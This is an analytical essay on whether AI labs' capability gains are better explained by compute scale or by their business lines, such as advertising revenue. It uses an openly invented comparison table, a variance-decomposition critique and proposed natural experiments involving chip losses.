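Scale is the better explanation for a company's progress if firms in different businesses make equal progress with the same amount of computing for AI research. The invented figures below show progress in points on a capability scale.

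| Company | 100,000 research chips | 200,000 research chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising company | 10 points a year | 13 points a year |
| Laboratory funded by investors | 10 points a year | 13 points a year |

Knowing a company's business adds nothing here once we know how many chips its researchers have. If the laboratory gained only 7 and 10 points, the advertising company would have another advantage, such as better data, engineers or chip designs.

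The companies' actual results fit an explanation based on scale better than one based on line of business, though there are few companies to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without an older business of their own, while Meta fell behind despite its advertising income. Amazon spent more on infrastructure than Google without producing a leading model, but much of that infrastructure served cloud customers and other businesses, so total spending can be a misleading measure of scale.

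Measuring how much of the difference between models each factor explains can't settle how to divide the credit, because the result depends on which companies are in the sample. If every laboratory had the same number of chips, chips would explain none of the differences between their models, even though no laboratory could train a model without them. Lewontin made this criticism of the analysis of variance, a method for dividing variation among its causes, and Northcott extends it. The criticism also applies to language models. Compute's share of the variation in their scores rises from 32% to 45% when Mertens and colleagues include only major developers.

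Comparing companies with equal computing fleets also hides a business line's main contribution, which is paying for the fleet. Advertising revenue, for example, can buy the chips used to train a model, so even if scale explains the model's quality, advertising explains how the company could afford to train it. Such income probably mattered more before investors would lend against expected AI revenue.

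A sudden change in one link of this chain would be more informative than another comparison of companies. Suppose a company's advertising income collapsed but it borrowed enough to keep its researchers' chips. If its models kept improving at the same rate, that would be evidence that scale explains the progress. If progress slowed, the business must have been supplying something besides chips. The US licensing rule for overseas data centres could provide the opposite test, because it may take chips away from Chinese companies without changing what else they sell. Suppose an advertising company and a start-up each lose half their research chips. If both slow down equally, and the advertising company recovers only once it has bought replacements, then its business matters because it pays for scale.
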